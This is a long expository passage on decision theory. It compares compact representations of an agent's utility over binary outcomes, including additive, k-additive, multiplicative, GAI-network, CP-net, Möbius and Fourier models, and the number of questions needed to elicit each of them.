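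*Efficiently finding small representations for LTFs* (Håstad, 2025) gives a method for shrinking needlessly large weights in a threshold function without going through all 2^n combinations. It runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). If the weights are far larger than 2^n, most totals are far from the cutoff, and dropping the last binary digit of every weight changes no answers. The method finds the few combinations whose totals are close to the cutoff and shrinks the weights while preserving those totals. The final weights take on the order of n² bits each, more than the n log n bits that suffice in principle.

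### An interview with gambles

Finding the numbers for a model takes more work than storing them. An interviewer can use a standard gamble, the method that gave the traveller's utility for Bangkok. The worst combination has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. For any other combination, the agent compares getting it for certain with a lottery that gives the best combination with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The combination's utility is the value of p at which the agent is indifferent between the two.

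For an additive model, the interviewer first asks whether the agent wants each outcome, which takes n simple choices. The answers identify the best combination, in which every outcome is as the agent wants, and the worst, in which none is. The interviewer then runs one standard gamble for each outcome except the last, using the combination in which only that outcome is as the agent wants. Each gamble gives that outcome's weight, and the last weight is 1 minus the sum of the others.

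The flat-hunter's values run from 1 to 10. A flat that is only central has value 5, so she is indifferent when p = (5 − 1)/9 = 4/9. For a flat that is only large, p is 2/9. The three weights sum to 1, so the weight of "cheap" must be 3/9. An interviewer who assumes additivity can therefore work out all eight values from two gambles, while one who doesn't needs six, one for every flat except the best and the worst.

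Finding a point of indifference takes several choices. If each choice halves the range in which p can lie, seven choices narrow it to a width of 1/128. For ten outcomes, the additive interview takes 10 choices to find out what the agent wants and 9 × 7 = 63 to measure the weights, 73 in all. For the full table, the interviewer must first find the best and worst of the 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,534 comparisons. The agent compares the combinations in 512 pairs, and then finding the best of the winners and the worst of the losers takes 511 comparisons each. Measuring the table's remaining entries takes another 1,022 × 7 = 7,154 choices. Černý, Sychrovský and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* that specifying an arbitrary function of sets takes exponentially many values, which is a heavy burden when each value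 has to come from an outside source.

The shorter interview gives wrong answers if the agent's values aren't additive. In the altered flat table, where the best flat has value 13, the two gambles give 4/12 for "central" and 2/12 for "large". The interviewer assigns the remaining 6/12 to "cheap", but a third gamble would have given 3/12. The three measured weights would then sum to 9/12, and the missing 3/12 is the bonus of 3 for having all three merits, on a scale 12 units long. One extra gamble can therefore show that the values aren't additive, but it doesn't always, since positive and negative interactions can cancel and leave the weights summing to 1.

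### How few comparisons fix a ranking

To learn only how an agent ranks sure combinations, we can ask which of two sets of outcomes is better. *Answers to Two Questions of Fishburn on Subset Comparisons* (Christian and Slinko, 2005) gives an example with three outcomes, where the agent wants all of them and the ranking comes from weights. If {1} ranks below {2} and {1,2} ranks below {3}, these two comparisons determine the order of all eight sets: none, {1}, {2}, {1,2}, {3}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. If {3} instead ranks below {1,2}, three comparisons are necessary: {1} below {2}, {2} below {3}, and {3} below {1,2}.

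Fishburn, Pekeč and Reeds (2002), in *Subset Comparisons for Additive Linear Orders*, call two sets a critical pair if the sets share no outcomes and are neighbours in the ranking. They showed that the critical pairs determine the entire ranking, and that the shortest list of comparisons that does so consists only of critical pairs. They also conjectured that at least n − 1 comparisons are always needed, which Christian and Slinko proved.

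The proof uses the regions described above. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 removes one dimension, so each ranking corresponds to a bounded region with flat sides in n − 1 dimensions. Such a region has at least n sides, just as a polygon has at least three. Each side is a comparison that the list must include, unless the side lies where some weight is zero. That comparison isn't needed because we already know that the agent wants every outcome. At most one side can lie there, because only the smallest weight can reach zero while the others stay positive. The list must therefore include at least n − 1 comparisons.

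*Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings* (Christian, Conder and Slinko) lists the smallest sets of comparisons that determine each of the 14 additive rankings of four outcomes (with the order of the single outcomes fixed). Two rankings need three comparisons, nine need four and three need five. With six outcomes, 180 of the 124,187 rankings need only five comparisons, and 20 need thirteen, the maximum.

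These short lists can confirm a ranking that someone already knows, but an interviewer who doesn't know it can't tell in advance which comparisons to ask for. Each answer provides at most one bit, so the interviewer needs at least as many questions as the ranking has bits. If the agent wants all five outcomes but their order is unknown, there are 516 × 120 = 61,920 additive rankings. Any strategy then needs at least 16 questions in the worst case to identify the right one, although eight well-chosen comparisons would be enough to confirm it. Fishburn and his co-authors observe that for small n, an interviewer can achieve the minimum by first ordering the single outcomes.

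Often the agent needs only the best available combination, not the complete ranking. If every combination is available and values are additive, n questions are enough, one for each outcome. Without additivity, finding the best of 1,024 combinations takes 1,023 comparisons, because every other combination has to lose at least one comparison.

Constraints such as a budget make the additive case harder, because the agent may have to give up one outcome for another. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of comparisons needed still grows only slightly faster than n², whichever combinations are available. But working out which comparisons to make, and what follows from them, can take exponential time.

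Cohen-Addad and colleagues have another method that recovers the ranking of all combinations, including ties, when the weights are whole numbers no larger than B. It uses on the order of nB log(nB) comparisons. Whenever the agent is indifferent between two sets, the method records an equation between their weights, and it uses these equations to infer other ties without asking. This avoids many comparisons if, for example, ten weights all lie between 1 and 10, because the 1,024 combinations then share at most 100 different totals. The method doesn't help with a ranking that has no ties, since B must then be nearly as large as 2^n.

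The bit count implies that finding an arbitrary ranking of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no outcomes takes at least 8,769 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 9,217.

### When the answers are noisy

All these counts assume that the agent never makes a mistake. A standard model of noisy choice, usually called the Bradley–Terry model, instead assumes that the agent chooses the better of two combinations with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in their utilities. The agent then chooses the better combination 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 2.

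The number of answers needed now depends on how many magnitudes we must estimate. The baseline drops out of every comparison, and the noise fixes the unit, so the additive model has n magnitudes and the full table has 2^n − 1. Suppose the agent compares M pairs of combinations drawn at random, and we fit a model with k magnitudes to the answers by maximum likelihood. By the usual large-sample formula, the squared error of an estimated difference, averaged over all pairs, is at least 4k/M. The error is close to 4k/M when most choices are nearly even, and larger when they are lopsided, because each answer then gives less information about the size of the difference.

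A typical error of 0.25 therefore takes at least 64 comparisons per magnitude.

| Outcomes | Additive model | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 | 65,472 |
| 20 | 1,280 | about 67 million |
| 30 | 1,920 | about 69 billion |

The additive model needs fewer questions because each answer gives information about every outcome that differs between the two combinations, on average about half of all outcomes. In the full table, each answer gives direct information about only two entries.

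When answers are noisy, learning the exact ranking takes many comparisons, even if values are additive. Suppose the best and worst combinations of ten outcomes are 10 units apart. All 1,024 values lie in that range, so at least two are less than 0.01 apart. With random pairs, reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes at least 400,000 comparisons. A few hundred answers can give good estimates of the weights but still leave many close combinations in the wrong order.

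More answers also can't make an additive model fit values that aren't additive. For the altered flat table, the additive model with the smallest total squared error has a baseline of 0.25 and weights of 4.75 for central, 2.75 for large and 3.75 for cheap. It gives the best flat a value of 11.5 instead of 13, and it rates every flat with exactly two merits 0.75 too high. A full table would get all eight values right with enough answers, but it has to estimate seven magnitudes instead of three.

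## What lies between a sum and a full table?

An agent whose values aren't additive may still need far fewer numbers than a full table. In the altered table of flats, where a flat with all three merits is worth 13 instead of 10, adding one number to the additive model was enough to make it fit. With twenty outcomes, the additive model has 21 numbers and the full table has 1,048,576, so a model can have many more numbers than the additive one and still be much smaller than the full table.

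### One coefficient for every subset

We can rewrite any table over binary outcomes exactly as a sum with one coefficient for each subset of the outcomes. This is the Möbius expansion. For three outcomes, where each x is 1 if the outcome holds and 0 if it doesn't, the expansion is

u = m0 + m1·x1 + m2·x2 + m3·x3 + m12·x1·x2 + m13·x1·x3 + m23·x2·x3 + m123·x1·x2·x3.

A product such as x1·x2 equals 1 only when both outcomes hold, so the value of a combination is the sum of the coefficients for all subsets of the outcomes that hold. Here m0 is the baseline; m1, m2 and m3 are weights; and the rest are interactions.

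To find the coefficients, we start with the smallest subsets. The baseline is the value when nothing holds. After that, each coefficient is the value of its combination minus all the coefficients already found for smaller subsets of it. This always works and has only one possible result. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give the general formula. If v(T) is the value when exactly the outcomes in T hold, then

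m(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T) over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of outcomes in S. For a pair, this is the interaction formula used earlier. For three outcomes, it is

m123 = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(none).

One example is the flat-hunter who spends her rent savings on taxis. Her values match those in the original flat table, except that a large, cheap flat in the suburbs is worth 9 instead of 6.

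| Merits of the flat | Value | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Central | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Large | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Cheap | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Central, large | 7 | 7 − 1 − 4 − 2 = 0 |
| Central, cheap | 8 | 8 − 1 − 4 − 3 = 0 |
| Large, cheap | 9 | 9 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 3 |
| All three | 10 | 10 − 1 − 4 − 2 − 3 − 3 = −3 |

A flat that is both large and cheap gets a bonus of 3. The last coefficient cancels this bonus if the flat is central, because she then doesn't need taxis.

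The expansion has 2^n coefficients, as many as the table has entries, so it saves space only if many of the coefficients are zero.

### Leaving out the higher orders

The k-additive model keeps the coefficients for all subsets of up to k outcomes and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, it is the additive model. With twenty outcomes and k = 2, it has a baseline, 20 weights and 190 pair interactions, or 211 numbers. Raising k to 3 adds 1,140 three-way interactions, for a total of 1,351.

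| Outcomes | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 31 | 466 | 4,526 | 1,073,741,824 |

Adding interactions between pairs of outcomes makes it possible to represent many preferences that weights alone cannot. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of a school that marks students in mathematics, physics and languages and cares most about science. Among students with 40 out of 100 in mathematics, the school prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to one with those two marks swapped. It has the opposite preference among students with 80 in mathematics. If we replace the marks with pass or fail, we can produce the same reversal with weights of 4 for mathematics, 3 for physics and 2 for languages, and an interaction of −2 between mathematics and physics. Passing physics then adds 3 for a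 student who fails mathematics and 1 for a student who passes it, while passing languages adds 2 for both.

When we fit such a model to an agent's answers, negative interactions can make it imply that an outcome the agent wants would make things worse. Suppose the agent wants every outcome, but the fitted model gives one outcome a weight of 3 and interactions of −2 with two others. If both of the others hold, adding this outcome changes the total by 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. To rule this out for twenty outcomes, we would have to check each outcome against every combination of the other nineteen, which means checking 20 × 2^19 = 10,485,760 inequalities.

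Grabisch and Labreuche prove that for k = 2 the number of conditions needs to grow only with the square of the number of attributes. With binary outcomes, we can see why by rewriting the negative interactions. The term −2·x1·x2 equals a bonus of 2 for having at least one of the two outcomes, minus 2·x1 and minus 2·x2. After we rewrite every negative interaction this way, an outcome's remaining weight is the amount it adds in the worst case, when all its substitutes hold and none of its complements do. If no outcome ever makes things worse, none of these remaining weights is negative. The model is then a sum of non-negative amounts for single outcomes, for pairs in which both hold, and for pairs in which at least one holds. With twenty outcomes there are 20 + 190 + 190 = 400 such amounts, so 400 conditions replace ten million.

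### One extra number for all the interactions

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives includes a model that costs only one number more than the additive one. In this multiplicative form, with the baseline set to 0,

1 + c·u = (1 + c·w1·x1) × (1 + c·w2·x2) × … × (1 + c·wn·xn).

Multiplying this out for two outcomes gives u = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + c·w1·w2·x1·x2. In general, the interaction of any group of outcomes is the product of their weights, multiplied by c once for each outcome after the first. All 2^n coefficients can therefore be nonzero, although the model has only n weights, c and a baseline, or 22 numbers for twenty outcomes. As c approaches 0, the interactions vanish and the model becomes additive.

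The agent who cares about health and wealth assigns 5 to having both, 2 and 1 to having only one, and 0 to having neither. The weights are 2 and 1 and the interaction is 2, so c must be 1. For having both, the formula then gives 1 + u = 3 × 2 = 6, so u = 5, which matches the agent's value.

Bacchus and Grove report that the utility function is either multiplicative or additive if the agent's preferences between lotteries over any group of outcomes never depend on how the others are fixed. The multiplicative form meets this condition because fixing some outcomes fixes their factors in the product. As long as these factors are positive, they change only the zero and unit of the utility scale for the remaining outcomes.

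But a single number c now has to account for every interaction. If all weights are positive, either all pairs of outcomes are complements or all pairs are substitutes. The model therefore can't represent a traveller for whom a flight and a hotel room are complements but two outings on the same day are substitutes. It also can't represent the altered flat table. The pair interactions there are zero, which forces c to be 0, so the model can't include the bonus of 3 for a flat with all three merits.

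Bacchus and Grove also point out that a product is harder to compute with when outcomes are uncertain. The expected value of a product usually depends on how likely the outcomes are to occur together, while the expected value of a sum does not.

Keeney and Raiffa's multilinear form requires only that each attribute be utility independent, meaning that preferences between lotteries over that attribute don't depend on the fixed values of the others. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2004) describes the form as giving each attribute a subvalue scaled from 0 to 1. For each group of attributes, the form multiplies the group's subvalues together and then by a constant. The value of a combination is the sum of these products over all groups.

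The multilinear form needs far fewer numbers than a full table when attributes have many possible values. Five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. The multilinear form needs eight numbers for each attribute, because the subvalues of the best and worst values are fixed at 1 and 0. It also needs 32 constants, including the baseline, for a total of 72 numbers.

With binary outcomes the saving disappears. Each outcome's subvalue can only be 0 or 1, so it is just x, and the multilinear form is the Möbius expansion again, with one constant per subset. The condition also rules out very little, because lotteries over a single yes-or-no outcome differ only in how likely the outcome is. It requires only that the agent always wants the outcome, always wants to avoid it, or is always indifferent to it.

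### Sums of small tables

The k-additive model has a number for every interaction among up to k outcomes, even if the agent's preferences don't depend on it. A generalized additive model includes interactions only within particular groups of outcomes. It is a sum of small tables, each covering a few outcomes, and two tables may share an outcome.

In *GAI-Networks*, Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz describe a diner who chooses a main course, a wine and a dessert. The diner cares most about matching the wine to the main course, with red for meat and white for fish. The diner also prefers meat to fish, and prefers ice cream after meat but cake after fish, though these preferences matter less. Two tables can represent all of these preferences.

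| | Red wine | White wine | Cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fish | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Meat, red wine and ice cream have a value of 6 + 1 = 7, the highest of the eight menus. No additive model could represent these preferences, because meat is better than fish with red wine but worse with white.

Once we fix the main course, though, wine and dessert no longer interact. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence. Suppose we split the outcomes into three groups, X, Y and Z. X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z if they are additively independent however we fix the outcomes in Z. This holds if and only if the utility function is the sum of a table over X and Z and a table over Y and Z.

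The diner's two tables have eight entries, but six numbers are enough to score all eight menus. We can add any amount to the meat row of the wine table and subtract it from the meat row of the dessert table without changing any menu's total, and the same goes for fish, so two of the entries are redundant. The Möbius expansion also has six terms: a baseline, three weights, an interaction between main course and wine, and another between main course and dessert.

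### Reading the tables off a graph

To find which tables an agent needs, Bacchus and Grove use a graph with one point per outcome. They draw a line between two outcomes unless the two are additively independent when all the others are held fixed. An interviewer could test a pair with the two coin tosses from earlier. If the agent is indifferent between the tosses no matter how the other outcomes are fixed, the pair gets no line.

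Bacchus and Grove prove that this graph shows every conditional additive independence. X and Y are independent given Z exactly when every path from X to Y passes through Z. The utility function is always a sum of tables, one for each maximal clique in the graph. A clique is a set of points that are all directly connected to one another, and it is maximal if no other point can be added.

For binary outcomes, we can check this with the Möbius expansion. Two outcomes have a line between them exactly when some non-zero coefficient involves both. The outcomes in any non-zero coefficient are therefore all connected to one another, so some maximal clique contains them all, and we can include the coefficient's term in that clique's table. In the diner's graph, lines connect the main course to the wine and to the dessert. These two pairs are the maximal cliques, and they give the two tables above.

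The graph doesn't always lead to the shortest model. Suppose all 190 pairs of twenty outcomes interact, but there are no higher-order interactions. Every point is then connected to every other, so the only maximal clique contains all twenty outcomes. A model built from the graph needs a table of 1,048,576 entries, although 211 numbers would be enough. Bacchus and Grove show the same problem with three variables, where the graph of a sum of three pairwise tables is a triangle.

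Bacchus and Grove therefore define a condition called generalized additive independence. It holds for a given list of groups if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that agree, for every group, on how likely each combination of that group's outcomes is. The condition holds if and only if the utility function is a sum of tables over those groups, a model Fishburn had introduced in 1967. But Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could reasonably find such groups by testing for the condition directly, so the simpler conditional independencies remain useful.

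### How the largest table sets the cost

A table over k binary outcomes has 2^k entries, so the number of entries in a generalized additive model grows in proportion to the number of tables but exponentially with the number of outcomes in the largest table.

Suppose an agent can go out or stay in on each of twenty consecutive evenings. Each evening out has its own value, but going out two evenings in a row is tiring. The utility function is then a sum of 19 tables, for evenings 1 and 2, evenings 2 and 3, and so on, with 19 × 4 = 76 entries. Evenings 2 to 19 each appear in two tables. For each of these 18 evenings, we can add an amount to the entries for going out in one table and subtract it from those in the other without changing the utility of any outcome. We can do the same for staying in, so 36 of the 76 entries are redundant. That leaves 40 independent numbers, which can be written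 as a baseline, 20 weights and 19 interactions between neighbouring evenings.

If tiredness lasts longer, each table has to cover more evenings in a row.

| Evenings per table | Tables | Entries | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 21 |
| 2 | 19 | 76 | 40 |
| 3 | 18 | 144 | 76 |
| 5 | 16 | 512 | 272 |
| 10 | 11 | 11,264 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The redundancy is greater when many tables overlap. In *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012) consider a program that has no information about which outcomes interact and so includes a table for every set of at most k outcomes. By their formula, twenty outcomes and k = 2 require 801 entries, although 211 coefficients carry the same information. They also show that linear programming can find entries that agree with a given list of comparisons,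 as it can find weights for an additive model.

A chain of small tables also makes it easy to find the best combination, using a method that Gonzales and colleagues describe. For the twenty evenings, we first find the best choice for evening 1 if the agent goes out on evening 2, and the best choice if not. We add the values of these two choices to the next table, then drop evening 1 and repeat the step for evening 2. After 19 such steps, only evening 20 is left to choose. The search can still be slow when a model has few numbers. If all 190 pairs interact, the model has only 211 numbers, but no known method quickly finds the best combination in every case.

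### Asking about tables that overlap

*Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* says this flexibility requires "much more complex elicitation". In an additive model, an interviewer can ask about each outcome separately because only constants can move between the subvalues. When tables share outcomes, more than constants can move between them.

The diner's wine table gives 6 to meat with red wine and 4 to fish with white. If we subtract 5 from the meat row of that table and add 5 to the meat row of the dessert table, every menu keeps its value, but the wine table now gives 1 to meat with red wine, less than the 4 for fish with white. So we can't tell from the wine table alone which pairing the diner likes better. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) describes this as utility flowing from one table to another through the attributes they share.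 Grabisch and Labreuche give an example in which the total utility never falls as an attribute improves, but the value from one of the tables does.

Gonzales and Perny solve the problem by choosing a reference combination and a rule that assigns each shared contribution to one table. For the twenty evenings, the reference could be staying in every night. Under their rule, when two tables share an evening, any value that depends only on that evening goes in the later table. The value of going out only on evening 2 therefore goes in the table for evenings 2 and 3.

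The interviewer can now assign utility 0 to staying in every night and utility 1 to going out only on evening 1, then use standard gambles to find the rest. A gamble about going out only on evening 2 gives an entry in the second table. A gamble about going out only on evenings 1 and 2 gives the sum of that entry and one from the first table, so the interviewer subtracts the known entry to get the one from the first table. The whole chain takes one gamble for each single evening except the first and one for each pair of neighbouring evenings, 19 + 19 = 38 in all, compared with 1,048,574 for a full table.

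Gonzales and Perny argue that these gambles are easy to think about because their combinations differ in only a few attributes, but they consider it unreasonable to ask about tables with more than three attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier object that each gamble still involves a complete combination, here a plan for all twenty evenings. Their *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007) cites research on consumers suggesting that people can compare options on no more than five or six attributes.

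Their alternative is to ask mostly local questions. To fill in the table for evenings 5 and 6, the interviewer asks the agent to assume that it stays home on evenings 4 and 7 and that the other sixteen evenings stay the same, whatever they are. The interviewer has to fix evenings 4 and 7 because they share tables with 5 and 6. If the agent has already gone out on evening 4, for example, another evening out adds less. Once evenings 4 and 7 are fixed, the other sixteen add the same amount to every option, so they can't affect the answer.

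Local answers show where each entry lies between the best and worst entries of its own table, but not how large that gap is compared with the gaps in other tables. To learn that, the interviewer has to ask about two complete combinations per table, or one if the reference combination is also the worst. For the twenty evenings, this means up to 38 questions about complete plans, so with tables this small, the local method may not reduce the number of such questions. It is more useful when tables are large.

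The interviewer must also avoid counting shared outcomes twice. For three evenings, the value of a plan is

u(x1, x2, x3) = u(x1, x2, 0) + u(0, x2, x3) − u(0, x2, 0).

The first two terms both include what evening 2 contributes by itself, so the last term takes it away once.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested their methods on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. Thirteen tables, each over at most five attributes, represent a customer's utility with 378 numbers. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, a program chose each question by how much the answer was expected to improve its recommendation. After 50 questions, the loss from recommending a car other than the best one had fallen by at least half. With randomly chosen questions, it fell by at most 20 per cent after 100.

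In the minimax-regret paper, Braziunas and Boutilier had the program recommend the car with the smallest worst-case loss. On average, that loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only the strategies that included questions about complete cars reduced it to zero.

These results suggest that a good recommendation takes far fewer than 378 answers. But the customers in both tests were simulated and never made a mistake. The program also started with a list of which attributes shared a table, and in the test with 50 questions it started with the best and worst values for each table too. A real interviewer would first have to find out which attributes interact, a problem Braziunas and Boutilier leave to later work.

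### Conditional rankings and weighted formulas

A CP-net (conditional preference network) uses no numbers. For each outcome, it records whether the agent prefers that outcome to hold, all else being equal, and this preference may depend on a few other outcomes. A diner might prefer red wine with meat and white with fish, whatever the dessert. With twenty outcomes, if the preference about each one after the first depends only on the outcome before it, the network consists of 1 + 19 × 2 = 39 yes-or-no facts.

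If the dependencies don't form a circle, we can easily find the best combination by first settling the outcomes that depend on nothing else and then working through the ones that depend on them. But the dependencies do form a circle for the diner in the example above. Meat is better with red wine and fish with white, so the best main course depends on the wine and the best wine depends on the main course. Bigot and colleagues note that CP-nets without circles can't represent most complete rankings.

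CP-nets also can't express how much one outcome matters compared with another, so they can't represent some preferences that an additive model can. In an example from Gonzales and colleagues, a train passenger prefers second class to first, a non-smoking carriage to a smoking one, and the cheaper travel period to the more expensive one. A CP-net can record these three preferences, but not that the passenger would rather travel first class without smoke than second class with it, or that the travel period matters most to them. An additive model with weights of 1 for second class, 2 for non-smoking and 4 for the cheaper period produces exactly the ranking in the example, so Gonzales and colleagues didn't need to treat class and smoking as interacting and give them a joint table.

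TCP-nets, an extension of CP-nets, can record that one attribute is more important than another. But if there are five classes of fare, the passenger might pay slightly more to avoid smoke but not a lot more, and TCP-nets can't express that difference. A CP-net can, however, leave two combinations unranked, whereas an ordinary utility function has to rank every pair.

With weighted logical formulas, the agent assigns points to statements, such as "outcome 1 holds and outcome 2 does not", instead of filling in tables. The value of a combination is the sum of the points for the statements that are true of it. If each statement mentions only one outcome, the model is additive. If each statement is that all the outcomes in some group hold, the result is the Möbius expansion. Using other kinds of statements can be much shorter than the expansion. For example, "at least one of these ten outcomes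 holds" is a single formula, but its Möbius expansion has 1,023 non-zero coefficients.

Weighted formulas can represent every full table, because a formula can describe any single combination, but this may take one formula per combination. Restricting the formulas reduces what they can express. For example, if all points are positive and each formula says only that certain outcomes hold together, outcomes can never be substitutes. Without restrictions, finding the best combination can be very hard, because it includes the problem of deciding whether a list of formulas can all be true at once.

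### Short in one basis, long in another

How many terms a model needs depends on its basis, the set of functions it adds together. The Möbius expansion uses products of outcomes, while the Fourier expansion uses parities. The parity of a subset is 1 if an even number of its outcomes hold and −1 if an odd number do. Every table over n binary outcomes is a sum of the 2^n parities, each multiplied by a coefficient. To calculate a subset's coefficient, we multiply the table's value for each combination of outcomes by the subset's parity for that combination, then average over all 2^n combinations.

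If an agent gets 1 when all n outcomes hold and 0 otherwise, the Möbius expansion has a single term, x1·x2·…·xn. To convert this term to the Fourier expansion, we replace each x with (1 − p)/2, where p is the parity of that outcome alone. Multiplying out the n factors produces all 2^n parities, each with a coefficient of 1/2^n or −1/2^n. For twenty outcomes, one Möbius term becomes 1,048,576 Fourier terms.

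Now suppose the agent gets 1 if an odd number of outcomes hold and 0 otherwise. The Fourier expansion is 1/2 minus half the parity of all n outcomes. For the Möbius expansion, we replace each p by 1 − 2x and multiply out, which gives a non-zero coefficient to every subset except the empty one. For two outcomes, the result is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Each additional outcome in a subset multiplies the coefficient by −2, so with twenty outcomes the coefficient of the full set is −524,288, although the values are only 0 and 1.

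For three outcomes, the coefficients are as follows.

| Outcomes in the subset | All three hold: Möbius | All three hold: Fourier | An odd number hold: Möbius | An odd number hold: Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1/8 | 4 | −1/2 |

The highest order of interaction is the same in both bases, because replacing each x by (1 − p)/2, or each p by 1 − 2x, never creates a product of more outcomes than before. An agent whose values are k-additive in one basis is k-additive in the other, so the count of 211 numbers for twenty outcomes and k = 2 applies to both, although the number of non-zero coefficients can differ.

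However, dropping the higher-order terms from the two expansions can give different models. For the altered flat table, keeping only the baseline and weights of the Möbius expansion gives the original 1, 4, 2 and 3, which are correct for seven flats and wrong by 3 for the best one. Keeping only the corresponding terms of the Fourier expansion gives the least-squares model found earlier, which is wrong about five flats, but never by more than 1.5. Its total squared error is 4.5, compared with 9 for the Möbius model.

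Even within the Möbius expansion, the number of terms depends on how we describe the outcomes. The flat-hunter who takes taxis had six non-zero coefficients. If we replace "central" with "suburban", she has only five: a constant of 5, −4 for suburban, 2 for large, 3 for cheap, and 3 for all three together. "None of the twenty outcomes holds" has 1,048,576 Möbius terms, but only one if we describe each outcome by its negation. In the Fourier expansion, such a change only reverses the signs of some coefficients.

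We can make any utility function additive by inventing new outcomes. Shoham (1997) observes this in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, where he calls the yes-or-no ingredients of an agent's satisfaction "factors". For the altered flat table, adding "has all three merits" as a fourth factor with a weight of 3 is enough. In general, the number of factors ranges from about the logarithm of the number of combinations to about the number of combinations itself. With twenty outcomes, that is from about twenty to about a million. Shoham concedes that the factors may not correspond to anything intuitive. Their definitions also take up space, and most tables have long descriptions in any language.

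## Which interactions defeat compression?

An additive model can misrepresent preferences that have a short description, as it did with the altered flat table. Other tables involve interactions among so many outcomes that every k-additive model with a small k is also wrong, although a different kind of rule describes them in a few words. Some tables have no short description of any kind. A poor additive fit alone doesn't show which case applies.

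### How much a sum captures

We can measure how close an additive model comes by comparing its average squared error with the variance of the values, which is their average squared distance from the mean, treating all combinations as equally likely. The least-squares additive fit to the altered flat table has an average squared error of about 5 per cent of the variance, so it accounts for the other 95 per cent.

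An additive model fits much worse when many outcomes have value only together. Suppose a theatre company can put on a play only if the hall, cast, licence, set and lighting are all ready. The value is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. In the Fourier expansion of such a table with k outcomes, all 2^k coefficients have the same size. The variance is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the constant, so it has 2^k − 1 equal contributions. An additive model can include only the k contributions that involve a single outcome, so it captures k/(2^k − 1) of the variance. For the play this is 5/31, or 16 per cent.

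The result depends heavily on how likely each outcome is. Suppose each outcome holds with probability p, independently of the others. The best weight for an outcome is then p^(k−1), the probability that all the others hold. The k weighted outcomes together have variance k × p^(2k−2) × p(1 − p), while the table has variance p^k × (1 − p^k). Dividing the first by the second gives a share of

k × p^(k−1) × (1 − p) / (1 − p^k).

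This is the probability that exactly one outcome is missing, given that at least one is. When p is 0.9, a cancelled play is usually missing only one outcome, and the additive model does well.

| Outcomes that must all hold | Sum, p = 0.5 | Sum and pairs, p = 0.5 | Sum, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 16% | 48% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 59% |

The figure of 80 per cent for the play hides large errors in rare cases.

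| Things missing | How often | True value | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 7% | 0 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0 | −1.05 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0 | −1.71 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0 | −2.36 |

These errors matter if a choice makes the rare cases likely. Suppose the company can either have four things ready for certain or toss a coin that leaves either all five ready or only one. The coin toss gives an even chance of a play, and the certain option gives no chance. But the additive model rates the certain option higher, at 0.26 compared with −0.39 for the coin toss.

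Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, object to average error for a similar reason. The same average can come from moderate errors everywhere or large errors on a few combinations. They therefore use two numbers, one for how large the errors may be and one for how often the model may exceed that limit.

For some tables, a sum captures nothing. One example is a lamp with two or more switches that is on when an odd number of them are up, so flipping any switch turns it on or off. If all combinations of positions are equally likely, knowing all but one of the positions doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. The additive share is therefore zero, and so is the share of every k-additive model with k below the number of switches. A sum does better when each switch is more likely to be in one position than the other. If each switch is independently up with probability 0.9, the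 additive share is 78 per cent for two switches and 34 per cent for five.

### Complements, substitutes, vetoes and thresholds

The play is an extreme case of complements, and substitutes can be just as extreme. If five neighbours each have a spare key, someone locked out of their house may need only one of them to be at home. *On the Construction of Substitutes* (2018) gives the smallest such table, in which having neither of two items is worth 0 and having either or both is worth 1.

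If each neighbour is equally likely to be at home or away, a sum captures 16 per cent of the variance, as it did for the play, because only one combination in 32 differs from the rest. If each is at home with probability 0.9, the share falls below 0.05 per cent, yet a model that always predicts 1 is wrong only once in 100,000 cases. The share is low because the value hardly varies, so a low share doesn't always mean that the errors matter much.

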